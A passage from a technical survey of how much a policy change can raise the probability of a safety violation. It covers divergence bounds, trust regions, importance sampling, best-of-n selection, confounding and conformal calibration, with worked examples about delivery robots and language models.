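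Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a chi-squared penalty instead. Their penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, and they prove a lower bound on the true reward if the measured reward correlates with it under the base policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used chi-squared in a method that trains a language model directly on people's preferences between responses. Both results are about reward. To bound the probability of a dangerous response, a developer would need the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, and a bound on how often the original model produces dangerous responses. A penalty in the training objective doesn't guarantee any particular value of that divergence, so the developer would also have to measure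 or limit it.

### Trust regions

Reinforcement learning researchers also use divergences to keep an update from lowering the reward. They define a neighbourhood of the current policy, called a trust region, and look for a better policy inside it. The theory rests on an exact formula from Kakade and Langford (2002), the performance difference lemma. Applied to violations, it becomes

q − p = Σ E_new[A(sₜ, aₜ)], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

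Here A is the advantage of an action, the amount by which it raises the probability of a violation if the robot follows the base policy afterwards. At the junction, the shortcut raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.1, an advantage of 0.099, and the pavement lowers it by 0.001. A robot that takes the shortcut in 3 episodes out of 100 has an average advantage of 0.03 × 0.099 − 0.97 × 0.001 = 0.002, so q is 0.003.

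The formula averages over states that the new policy visits. Trust-region methods average over the old policy's states instead and subtract a penalty for the difference. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), Schulman, Levine and colleagues derived such a penalty from the largest divergence in any state. It was so strict that it would have allowed only tiny steps, so their practical algorithm limits the average KL to a fixed value. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the idea to costs, such as a charge for each step spent too close to a lorry. If the old policy meets a cost limit d and the update has an average KL of at most κ, the new policy's expected cost is at most

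d + √(2κ) γ a / (1 − γ)²,

where a is the largest expected advantage, in absolute terms, that the new policy has in any state, measured in cost. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less.

With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and a = 1, the additional term is 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, which allows practically no change in the policy.

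Even a small bound of this kind wouldn't directly limit the violation probability. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so an expected discounted cost of 0.001 is compatible with a violation in 2 per cent of episodes. The developer can convert the discounted bound into a bound on the violation probability by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones. In an episode of T steps, the violation probability is then at most the expected discounted cost divided by γ^(T−1). For 100 steps, this division multiplies the bound by 2.7, which is tolerable, but the result is useful only if the discounted bound is already informative.

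### What recent methods prove

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) uses KL divergence to correct a policy that outputs several possible manoeuvres at once, such as approaches to different parking spaces. At every step, the filter searches for a path that obeys all the constraints and to which the policy assigns high probability. It then carries out the first move and plans again.

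Their theorem bounds the reward lost through filtering by √2 γ a √κ / (1 − γ)², where a is now the largest absolute advantage of any action and κ is the largest KL in any state. The performance difference lemma and Pinsker's inequality directly give a tighter bound, √2 a √κ / (1 − γ), which is smaller by a factor of 99 when γ = 0.99. Both bounds require κ to be finite. But the filter outputs a single path, which Jun and Joa model as a Gaussian whose variance shrinks to zero. As it shrinks, the KL from the policy grows without limit, by about 1.15 nats per dimension for every tenfold reduction in variance. If a filter always picks one exact action where the policy spreads its probability over a continuous range, κ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound.

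The filter nevertheless worked well in simulation. With the longer of two planning horizons, the car reached a parking space in 99 of 100 scenarios and never collided. The car's safety came from the collision constraints and a known model of the car, and the KL only determined which of the permitted paths the filter chose. Jun and Joa note that the filter doesn't guarantee that a permitted path will still exist at the next step. If the 50 scenarios in one of the two layouts were independent draws, zero collisions would support a bound of 5.8 per cent on the probability of collision in that layout, at δ = 0.05. Jun and Joa compare the rewards with and without the filter to illustrate the theorem, but they measured the unfiltered reward without obstacles, so the environment differs as well as the policy.

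Total variation appears in a method for making robot arms safer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, retrain a policy over several rounds to avoid hazards such as poking an object with the gripper. In each round they reduce a safety cost and penalise the KL from the previous round's policy. They raise the weight of the cost in steps of Δη until it reaches 1. If the combined cost varies over a range Δℓ, the total variation between the old and new action distributions, averaged over the old policy's states, is at most

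√(Δη Δℓ / 2).

Wu and colleagues correctly add that total variation limits the change in the probability of any event. But the events here concern a single action, and a violation can happen at any point in an episode. With ten equal steps and a range of 1, the formula gives 0.22 per action, so the sum for an episode of five actions exceeds 1. To keep the sum below 0.01 for an episode of 100 actions, the developer would need 50 million rounds. The limits also add up across rounds, and with N equal steps their sum is √(N Δℓ / 2), so adding rounds loosens the overall limit.

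The paper also claims that the expected safety cost never rises from one round to the next. Its proof compares the old and new policies in the states that the old policy visits, but the theorem is about each policy in the states that it visits itself. A new policy can have a lower cost in the old policy's states and still reach worse states.

Their measurements give better evidence of safety than the theorem. In a simulated task of picking up two bottles, the share of runs without a violation rose from 36 to 89 per cent. Since q ≤ p + TV, this rise implies that the total variation distance between the old and new trajectory distributions is at least about 0.53, ignoring sampling error. A bound on the original policy's risk from a hazard missing from the cost would therefore guarantee little about the new policy. Wu and colleagues recommend treating the method as a way to reduce risk, not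 as a formal guarantee.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses "safe" in a different sense: a safe policy improvement is an update that doesn't make the expected reward substantially worse. The paper requires the importance ratio of every action to stay between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. In environments with finitely many states and actions, repeatedly choosing the best policy in this neighbourhood raises the reward until it is optimal. For policies that learn from a model of the environment, a further theorem bounds the possible loss of reward in terms of the model's prediction errors, provided that C is below 1/γ.

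None of these theorems bounds a violation probability, but the neighbourhood they use could give such a bound. Every ratio in it is within C − 1 of 1, so the per-step chi-squared divergence is at most (C − 1)². With C = 1.01, the divergence over 100 steps is at most 1.0001^100 − 1, or about 0.01. A violation probability of 0.01 could rise to at most 0.020, whereas multiplying it by 1.01^100 gives a bound of 0.027. These figures cover only one update, because the ratios of successive updates multiply.

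The algorithm that Delgrange and colleagues tested uses PPO's clipping, because strictly enforcing the neighbourhood is much harder in practice. Clipping discourages large ratios but doesn't prevent them. The typical clipping range of 20 per cent corresponds to C = 1.2, which meets the condition of the model-based theorem only if γ is below 0.83. Their agent did better than PPO on a set of 57 Atari games, but the comparison was based on reward, so it provides no evidence about rare violations.

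### Distances between distributions over policies

PAC-Bayesian bounds also contain a KL divergence, but between two distributions over policies. The developer chooses one, the prior, before seeing the data. After seeing the data, the developer chooses the other, the posterior, and draws a policy from it. The bound gets looser as the KL divergence between posterior and prior grows, which accounts for the developer having chosen the posterior after seeing the data.

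Suppose the developer has ten routing rules, gives each a prior probability of 1/10, and selects one after studying the test runs. The KL is ln 10, or 2.3. A PAC-Bayesian bound adds this to ln(1/δ), which has the same effect as dividing δ by ten, the usual correction for testing ten candidates. Unlike that correction, the PAC-Bayesian method also works for infinitely many policies, such as all settings of a neural network.

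The certificates of Zitouni and colleagues for expected reward are of this kind. For N recorded episodes of T steps and rewards between 0 and R, their margin of error is

√[ R² (1 − γ^(2T)) / (N (1 − γ²)) × τ × (KL + ln(√2/δ)) ].

The factor τ is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the robot's state hardly depends on where it started. It accounts for dependence between successive steps of an episode. τ is estimated from the data, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate overconfident.

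This margin does not measure how far the recording policy's trajectories differ from those of the policies under evaluation. The importance weights on the recorded episodes handle that difference separately, which causes difficulties when the weights are large. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL is zero, but the recordings may still come from a robot that behaves quite differently. Conversely, two networks with very different parameters can choose the same actions and so have identical trajectory distributions, even if moving from one to the other greatly loosens the PAC-Bayesian bound.

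The certificate also averages over the policies that the posterior might produce. If a similar bound put the average violation probability at 0.003, 3 policies in 1,000 could violate in every episode while the others never did. The bound would cover a developer who drew a policy at random from the posterior, but it wouldn't automatically apply to the posterior's central policy. Zitouni and colleagues want to know whether the reward measured in training will hold up on new episodes, an aim they distinguish from avoiding obstacles.

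## Long trajectories

Most of the bounds so far get worse as episodes get longer. With a cap c on every action, the bound for an episode of T actions grows as c^T, and the spread of the weights that a tester calculates from recordings also grows exponentially. The problem is worst for language models, because each token (a word or piece of a word) is a separate action and one response can contain thousands. Under a cap of 1.001, which lets no token become more than 0.1 per cent more likely, a response of 10,000 tokens can still become about 22,000 times as likely. At δ = 0.05, the developer would need about 66,000 responses without a violation for the multiplied bound to fall below 1.

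### Why the weights spread out

The weight w of a trajectory is the product of T action ratios. Under the base policy, each ratio averages 1 whatever has happened before, so the average weight stays at 1. The square of the ratio averages 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two policies in the current state. If this average is at least m in every state, each step multiplies the second moment E[w²] by at least m, so E[w²] is at least m^T after T steps.

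For the agent that chooses action A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, m is 1.04. Over 1,000 steps, the second moment reaches 10^17. A typical recorded episode contains about 500 A's and has a weight of 0.96^500, or roughly one billionth. The average weight stays at 1 only because of episodes with many more A's, which the base policy almost never produces.

In most samples of 1,000 runs, the weights would average less than 0.01, so the ordinary estimate of the violation probability would be far too low. The repaired bound, which counts missing weight as violations, would be close to 1.

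### How many runs reweighting needs

The second moment suggests that a tester needs about 10^17 runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this is often far too pessimistic. Let L be the KL divergence of the new trajectory distribution from the base one, which is the average of ln w under the new policy. About e^L runs are both necessary and sufficient, provided that ln w usually stays close to L. For a violation probability q and n = e^(L+t) runs, the average absolute error of the ordinary estimator is at most

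√q × [e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(ln w > L + t/2)],

where P is a probability under the new policy. With only e^(L−t) runs, the recorded weights will probably average well below 1.

For 1,000 steps of the two-action example, L is 20.1, so e^L is about 560 million. This threshold is approximate, because ln w has a standard deviation of 6.3, or a factor of about 500 in either direction. The KL grows in proportion to T, so the number of runs needed still grows exponentially, but more slowly than an estimate based on the variance would imply. The two measures can differ by any amount, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the variance is infinite and the KL is finite.

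A small absolute error isn't enough for rare violations, since an estimate of 0 is within 0.001 of a true value of 0.001. To get a small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the new policy's trajectory distribution with the same distribution conditioned on a violation. The KL divergence of this conditional distribution from the base distribution is at least ln(1/p), where p is the base policy's violation probability, so the tester needs on the order of 1/p runs or more, however similar the policies are. For the loading ramp that the base robot enters once in 100,000 episodes, that is on the order of 100,000 runs or more.

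A tester can't calculate L for a real robot, because it depends on the environment. The usual check is to estimate the variance from the recorded weights and stop when it looks small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this check will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however different the two policies are. Their example was 100 coin tosses, with the probability of heads changed from 0.5 to 0.7. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for sample sizes from 1 to a million, and was misleading about the actual error.

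*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on the KL of the recorded weights, but Chatterjee and Diaconis expect estimates of the KL to have similar problems. They suggest collecting data until the largest weight's average share of the total is below, say, 0.01. This check can also fail. In their counterexample, all outcomes but one have equal weights, and the remaining outcome, which the sample will probably miss, has half of the probability under the new distribution.

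### Choosing among complete outputs

The exponent disappears if the developer can cap the ratio of the whole output directly. Suppose a language model writes n independent responses to the same prompt and some rule picks one of them. The chosen response can violate the safety property only if at least one of the n does, so

v_new ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p.

The inequality holds for any selection rule, including a person's taste, and for responses of any length. It also holds on average over prompts with different violation probabilities. With a certified ε of 0.003 and 16 responses, the bound is 0.047. A rule that picks a violating response whenever there is one reaches this bound exactly if the true violation probability is 0.003. Attackers use such a rule when they sample repeatedly until a model produces something forbidden.

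Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study the version in which a reward function scores the n sampled responses and the highest-scoring one is selected. If no two responses have equal rewards, the probability of selecting a particular response is F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than this response and G is the probability that a single draw scores lower. F − G is the response's original probability, and F^n − G^n is at most n(F − G), so no response becomes more than n times as likely.

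Beirami and colleagues show that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL between best-of-n and the original model, not the exact value, as earlier papers had stated. If a model has two equally likely answers, for example, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Even a correct KL bound gives a much weaker safety bound here than the cap does. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Inverting this for p = 0.003 bounds the violation probability at 0.43, about nine times the 0.047 from the direct argument. The KL alone doesn't imply that every ratio is at most 16.

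Developers can also use rejection sampling, drawing responses until a filter accepts one. If the filter accepts a share A of the base model's responses to a prompt, the final response violates with probability P(violating and accepted)/A, which is at most p/A. A filter that accepts a quarter of responses can therefore raise the violation probability at most fourfold, even if it accepts every violating response.

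The acceptance rate must be per prompt, not an overall average. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 asks about explosives, and the model answers 1 per cent of these dangerously. A faulty filter accepts only the dangerous answers to these prompts and accepts every answer to the others, all of which are safe. It accepts 99 per cent of all responses, yet the violation probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, because the model keeps answering a question about explosives until it produces a dangerous answer. The developer can prevent this by allowing at most m attempts and then returning a fixed refusal. The violation probability for each prompt then rises by at most a factor of m, by the argument for n responses.

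Selection works only if the candidate outputs can be compared before any of them takes effect. A language model can write 16 plans and discard 15, but a robot can't undo 15 of 16 trips through the yard. The selection also has to happen once, at the end. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a blockwise version, in which the model picks the best of n continuations for one stretch of text after another. Each choice can raise the importance ratio by a factor of up to n, and these factors multiply, so two candidates for each of 20 blocks allow a ratio of about a million.

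### Departing from the base policy a few times

If the robot has to act in real time, the developer can limit how often it departs from the base policy. Suppose the new policy may use a different action distribution in at most k steps per episode, with a cap of c on the ratio in each, and otherwise follows the base policy. All the remaining ratios equal 1, so no trajectory has a ratio above c^k, and the change-of-measure identity gives

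v_new ≤ c^k × ε.

If the k steps are fixed in advance, this follows from the main theorem of Cloete and colleagues, which allows a separate cap for each step. The robot can also decide as it goes when to depart from the base policy, provided it counts its departures and returns to the base policy after the k-th. This choice adds no extra factor, because the limit c^k holds for each trajectory separately. A step counts as a departure whenever the two distributions differ, even if the robot takes its usual action.

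If ε = 0.009 and the acceptable bound is 0.1, the importance ratio can be capped at 1.62 at each of five departures, whether the episode has 20 steps or 1,000. If the new policy could depart at all 1,000 steps, the cap would have to be 1.0024. The delivery robot's new routing rule has k = 1, because it changes only the decision at the junction. For an agent controlled by a language model, the developer could combine a limit on departures with selection, so that the agent picks the best of four candidate actions at no more than three points in an episode. The factor is then at most 4³ = 64.

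### Ratios of state visits

Trajectory weights depend on the full history of actions, even when that history no longer matters. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent on a circle of states. The base policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the new policy with probability 0.4. After 100 steps, the trajectory weights have a variance of about 5 million. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the tester can estimate the average reward per step by correcting only for the current action. The weight is 0.67 for a clockwise move and 1.5 for a counterclockwise one. These weights have a variance of 0.17 for any episode length (the paper's appendix incorrectly gives zero).

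Usually the policies visit states at different rates. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s, and let w(s) = d_new(s)/d_base(s). The share of time that the new policy spends in a state s′ must equal the total of all the ways to get there:

d_new(s′) = Σ d_new(s) π_new(a|s) p(s′|s, a), summed over states s and actions a.

Writing both new quantities as ratios times base quantities, and dividing by d_base(s′), gives

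w(s′) = average of w(s) × π_new(a|s)/π_base(a|s) over the base policy's moves into s′.

The unknown transition probabilities enter the equation only through the average, which the tester can estimate from recorded moves. The equation determines w up to a constant factor, and requiring w to average 1 over the base policy's states sets that factor.

Suppose a robot patrols a site without stopping. At each step, it chooses the yard with probability 0.1 under the base policy and 0.3 under the new one. Otherwise, it chooses the pavement. The visit ratio w is then 3 for the yard and 0.78 for the pavement. The yard's value satisfies the equation because every move into the yard has an action ratio of 3, and w averages 1 over the states where those moves start.

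With continuous states, the recordings rarely contain two moves into exactly the same state, so nobody can calculate the average for each state separately. Liu and colleagues multiply the difference between the two sides by a test function of s′ and average it over all the recorded moves. The true ratio makes this average zero for every test function. They therefore train w to make it as small as possible for the worst function in a large collection. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, their method worked almost as well as running the new policy. Longer recordings improved its estimates but made those from ordinary importance sampling worse. Later methods, known as DICE, learn the same kind of ratio with other training objectives, and some don't need the base policy's action probabilities.

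The main drawback is that w has to be learned, while a trajectory weight can be computed directly from the two policies. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated reward is no larger than the worst remaining imbalance, if the collection of test functions includes the new policy's true value function. The tester doesn't know this function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't provide an ε and a δ. The base policy must still visit every state.

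The method also estimates an average over steps, while the violation probability concerns whole episodes. For a property like "stay out of the yard", the tester can multiply the average share of steps in the yard by T to get an upper bound on the probability of entering it at least once. The bound is loose if the robot tends to stay there. For "reach the goal in time without touching the hazard first", the state must include the clock and a record of whether the robot has touched the hazard. Each addition multiplies the number of states for which w has to be learned. A language model is the extreme case because its state is the prompt plus all the text so far. Each text can arise in only one way, so the visit ratio is again the product of all the token ratios.

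### Adding a predictive model

The tester can also reduce the spread by predicting violations with a model and using the weights only to correct the prediction. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, do this step by step. For violations, their estimator becomes

v̂ₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ × [zₜ + v̂ₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the predicted probability of a first violation from step t onwards if the agent takes action aₜ, and V(sₜ) is the average of Q over the new policy's actions. The importance ratio of action aₜ is ρₜ, and zₜ is 1 if the first violation happens at step t. The tester works backwards from the end of each recorded episode to its first step, then averages the results across episodes.

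Suppose the model predicts a violation in 8 per cent of trips through the yard, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The new robot goes through the yard in 3 episodes out of 100, so the model alone gives a violation rate of 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.0024. In the recordings, 1 episode in 100 goes through the yard, and each of these has a ratio of 3. The correction therefore averages 0.01 × 3 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.0006, and adding it to the model's figure gives the true rate of 0.003.

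The estimator is unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the ratios are correct and the model is fitted to separate data. It is called "doubly robust" because, when the ratios must also be estimated, it is still accurate in large samples if either the ratios or the model's predictions are right.

The gain in this example is small. The variance per run falls from 0.0090 to 0.0081, and a perfect model would hardly lower it further. The model can remove the variation that comes from the choice of route, but most of the variation comes from whether a lorry happens to be in the way. Jiang and Li prove that this remainder is unavoidable without further knowledge. If the state is the complete history, any unbiased estimator has a variance per run of at least

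Σ E[(w₁:ₜ₋₁)² × Var(V(sₜ))], with t running from 1 to T + 1.

In this formula, w₁:ₜ₋₁ is the product of the ratios before step t. V is now the true probability of a violation, and its variance measures how much the environment's next random transition can change that probability. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit when its model is perfect.

The squared products can still grow exponentially. Suppose that in the two-action example, a violation can happen only at the end of 1,000 steps, with probability 0.001 whatever the agent has done. The plain violation rate in the recordings would be an excellent estimate. But if a tester doesn't know that the actions are irrelevant and insists on an estimator that is unbiased in every environment, the estimator's variance is at least 10^14 per run. This minimum variance is lower if different histories lead to the same state, which is also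 when visit ratios help.

Jiang and Li also used the estimator to decide whether to accept new policies in mountain car, with episodes of 100 steps. It accepted better policies than importance sampling did. With deliberately bad candidates and 5,000 trajectories, it was at least as safe as importance sampling. However, the car's movements are deterministic, which suits the method. The acceptance rule subtracted a multiple of the standard error from the estimate, because strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic. Such approximations can fail when violations are rare, as they do for the ramp.

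### Sequence ratios in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models also uses these ratios, because the model that wrote the responses usually differs slightly from the one being updated. This may happen because developers reuse a batch for several updates, or use different software for generating text and for training. Algorithms often correct each token by its own ratio, which varies little but doesn't correct for the change in the distribution of whole responses. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response does correct for that change, but the product varies too much when responses are long.

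As a compromise, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, takes the T-th root of the product of the token ratios, which gives their geometric mean, and clips this mean once per response. Without the root, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the root is a biased correction for the change of distribution. The bias depends on length. A response of 100 tokens and one of 10,000 can both have a geometric mean ratio of 1.001, and GSPO then gives them the same weight, although the first has become 1.1 times as likely and the second 22,000 times. *ReSPO* (2026) criticises this and reshapes large ratios without the root, by applying the same fixed function to the full product at every length.

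Other methods discard responses that have drifted too far. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) first tried to keep the geometric mean between 0.999 and 1.001, but this rejected up to 99 per cent of the data, and training collapsed. Its final method averages an estimate of the KL over the tokens of each response and drops the response if the average is too high. The estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, and is a lower bound on the KL at each step. A lower bound may be good enough for filtering data, but a safety certificate would need an upper bound.

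Most of these methods stabilise training but provide no guarantees. Like PPO's clipping, they compare the model only with a recent version of itself and don't rule out large ratios.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves bounds for long sequences. In older trust-region theory, the bound on the error in the predicted reward grows with T², where T is the sequence length in tokens. The new bounds grow with T^(3/2) or T. At 10,000 tokens, these factors are 100 million, 1 million and 10,000, before multiplying by constants and the divergence per token. The method masks out every sequence in which the divergence at any token is too large. The paper claims the first non-vacuous guarantee that updates improve the reward in long tasks. That guarantee doesn't bound the violation probability, and the mask checks only sampled sequences.

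## When the ratio is unknown or the environment changes

The ratio argument needs known action probabilities, a log of everything that influenced the recorded actions, a base policy that covers the new one, and unchanged starting conditions and environment. Often at least one of these conditions fails, and what developers can still prove depends on which. Most substitutes for the ratio argument require a number that the recordings don't contain.

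### Estimating the ratio from samples

Suppose the delivery company moves its deliveries to rush hour. The routing rule stays the same, but the starting conditions change, and nobody knows how likely a particular start was before or is now. The tester has a list of old starts and can collect new ones by noting where the lorries are whenever an order comes in, without driving the robot.

The tester can estimate the ratio from two such samples by training a classifier to tell old starts from new ones. If the samples are equally large, a start to which the classifier assigns probability η of being new gets the weight η/(1 − η). This weight is 3 at η = 0.75, 99 at η = 0.99 and 199 at η = 0.995, so when η is near 1, an error of only 0.005 can roughly double the weight.

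Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate a ratio for whole trajectories. They describe each trajectory by p numbers and measure two distances, one to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data and one to its k-th nearest neighbour in a small deployment sample. The estimate is the training distance divided by the deployment distance, raised to the power p. When p is 10, overestimating the quotient by 10 per cent makes the estimated ratio about 2.6 times too large. They clip the weights for stability, but their proof that weighting recovers the deployment error rate applies to the exact ratio. For a changed policy, the developer would also have to run that policy to collect the deployment sample, which they wanted to avoid.

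If an estimate ŵ replaces the true ratio w, the expected weighted violation rate changes by at most the average of |ŵ − w| over the base policy's trajectories. A violation probability of 0.01 could be estimated as zero if an average error of 0.01 falls entirely on the violating trajectories. Recording more runs doesn't help unless ŵ improves too.

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, limit the weights directly. They predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity, and want each prediction to be a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, the coverage. Their method, kernel mean matching, picks weights between 0 and 30 so that the weighted old inputs and the new inputs have nearly the same averages for a large family of smooth functions. The largest remaining difference is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With confidence 1 − δ, the coverage misses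 its target by at most

K × MMD + 2e + (5 + √(ln(1/δ)/2)) / √ESS,

where ESS is the effective sample size of the weights, and K and e describe how well the family can represent the relation between inputs and prediction errors. Nobody knows that relation, so nobody can calculate K and e. The last term alone is 6.2/√ESS at δ = 0.05. It falls below 1 only when the effective sample size exceeds 38, and reducing it to 0.003 would take about 4.3 million. The theorem explains why matched, moderate weights work better than extreme ones, but it can't certify a rare violation.

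Where the old data barely overlap with the new, the method drops the new inputs that have too little support and reweights for the rest. The coverage guarantee then applies only to the inputs it keeps. In the experiments, the test molecules were the 15 per cent that lay farthest from the average molecule, and the selective version kept half of them. The table shows the average deviation from the target coverage, for targets between 50 and 90 per cent:

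| Data set | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Matching, half the molecules dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMES | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Tox21 | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| BBB-Martins | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| hERG | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| HIV | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

On the HIV data, classifier weights did worse than no weights. On BBB-Martins, even the selective version missed its target by 21 percentage points on average. Part of the selective version's advantage elsewhere probably comes from leaving out the hardest molecules.

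A delivery robot could also wait in the depot when its starting conditions are unlike any on record. The repaired bound for truncated weights counts unsupported trajectories as violations, whereas declining to start excludes them from the guarantee. This exclusion is reasonable only if waiting is safe.

### Actions that depended on unrecorded information

Suppose a human operator steered the robot during the recordings. The operator could see the yard from a window and usually avoided the shortcut when the yard was busy. The log contains the route but not what the operator saw.

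Suppose the yard is busy in 20 per cent of episodes. The operator took the shortcut in 4.8 per cent of quiet episodes and 0.8 per cent of busy ones, or 4 per cent overall. Half the trips through a busy yard end in a violation and none through a quiet yard do, so the recorded violation rate is 0.0008. A new policy takes the shortcut in 12 per cent of episodes, whether the yard is busy or not. The ratio for the shortcut calculated from the log is 0.12/0.04 = 3, which gives an estimated violation rate of 0.0024. The true rate is 0.12 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.012, five times as high, because the correct ratio for a busy yard is 0.12/0.008 = 15. More recordings would not correct the estimate, but would make the tester more confident in it.

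The view from the window is a hidden confounder, since it influenced both the action and the outcome. Sensitivity bounds are computed by assuming a limit on that influence. In the marginal sensitivity model, the odds of an action given everything the operator knew differ from the odds given the log by at most a factor Λ. The tester then gives the violating trajectories the largest weights that Λ allows. With Λ = 2, the largest weight for the shortcut is 5.9 and the bound, before allowing for sampling error, is 0.0047. This is still below the true value, and Λ must be about 5.2 or more for the bound to reach it. The tester can't learn this from the log, which would look the same if the operator had chosen at random and the yard were less dangerous.

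The problem gets worse as the number of decisions grows. If a confounder can make each of 21 rare actions 10 per cent less likely than estimated from the log, the weight of a trajectory can be too low by a factor of about 7 to 9. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight confounding at every decision can badly bias the estimate, and derives more useful bounds for cases where confounding affects only one decision.

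When the recorded agent is a program, the developer can avoid the problem by storing the probability of each action when the agent takes it. That probability reflects all the information available to the program, including any retrieved document missing from the log.

### Bounding how far outcomes move

A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each state. If that action changes even slightly, the new action had zero probability under the old policy, so there is no finite ratio. The outcomes may still be nearly the same, so the developer can try to bound how far an outcome moves instead of how much more likely it becomes.

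Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that has to pass a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car follows a plan, a fixed sequence of controls. They predict the pedestrian's path once and score each recorded run by the largest distance between the predicted path and the actual one. From 1,000 runs they take the 939th smallest score as a radius q. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of future runs under the same plan stay within q. A planner then looks for the plan that minimises its objective while keeping a safe distance from every path within q of the predicted one.

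A new plan changes how the pedestrian walks, so q no longer applies. Suppose each unit of change in the car's controls shifts the pedestrian's position by at most β metres, with their intentions and random influences held fixed. If no control changes by more than D, a pedestrian who would have stayed within q under the old plan stays within q + βD under the new one. So if the planner uses a radius of at least q + βD, then with confidence 1 − δ the new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, which is Theorem 1 of the paper. This is a PAC-style bound with α in the role of ε.

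The radius depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the radius. To break the circle, they assume that the best plan changes by at most L units for each metre of radius, and write κ = βL. The new radius r must then satisfy

r ≥ q + κ |r − r_old|.

If κ is below 1 and q is below the old radius, the smallest solution is (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ). With an old radius of 8 metres, q = 1.31 and κ = 0.6, the new radius is 3.82 metres. The car then drives the new plan, collects new runs and repeats the calculation. The first radius must already be safe, and the dynamics must respond smoothly enough for β to exist. Under further conditions, Theorem 3 shows that the radius settles if κ is below 1/3, apart from an error due to finite samples, and Theorem 4 shows that the plan's cost settles too.

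The calibration step needs many runs when failures are rare. It subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/2N) from α, so certifying α = 0.003 at δ = 0.05 would take more than 166,000 runs per update. If the tester uses the largest recorded score as q, the binomial formula needs 998 runs, and the displacement argument would work just as well with that choice of q.

In the pedestrian simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least 90 per cent of runs. When recalibration after each update left out the term βD, that share dropped to nearly zero in the early updates. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so a pedestrian outside the radius isn't necessarily in danger.

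They also simulated a drone flying among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates. They set κ to 0.6, which is too large for the convergence theorem, although the proof still gives convergence as long as every update shrinks the radius. No drone collided under any of the methods they compared, including those without the extra term, so the experiment doesn't show that the term was needed for safety. To cover all five neighbours at once, they calibrated a radius for each and used the largest. That guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each neighbour but only 50 per cent for all five together. Calibrating a single radius on the largest of the five deviations in each run would have guaranteed the intended 90 per cent for all five. The measured coverage still stayed above 90 per cent.

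### A safety margin that causes the accident

A follow-up paper, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to errors in a robot's model of its own movements. A safety controller uses this model to keep the robot away from a boundary, with a margin for the model's errors. The tester can calibrate the margin from recorded runs, but changing the margin changes how the robot moves, so the model's errors may differ from those in the recorded runs.

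In their first example, a robot must keep its position x above 0, but its model reverses the effect of steering. The recorded controller steers towards the boundary according to the model, so the robot actually moves away from it and every run is safe. The tester calibrates a margin that covers the model error in 90 per cent of these runs. A standard safety controller with that margin then steers away from the boundary according to the model, which drives the robot into it. With the paper's settings, every run under this controller violates the safety constraint.

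The repair again enlarges the margin by the most that the policy change can raise the score. By Theorem 1, the enlarged margin covers the new controller's model error with probability at least 1 − α. Theorem 2 then gives a safety guarantee if the controller can respect the margin in every state. In the example with reversed steering, no margin is large enough, because a margin of r produces a model error of 2r at the boundary. A correct calculation would find no solution, and the developer would have to fix the model.

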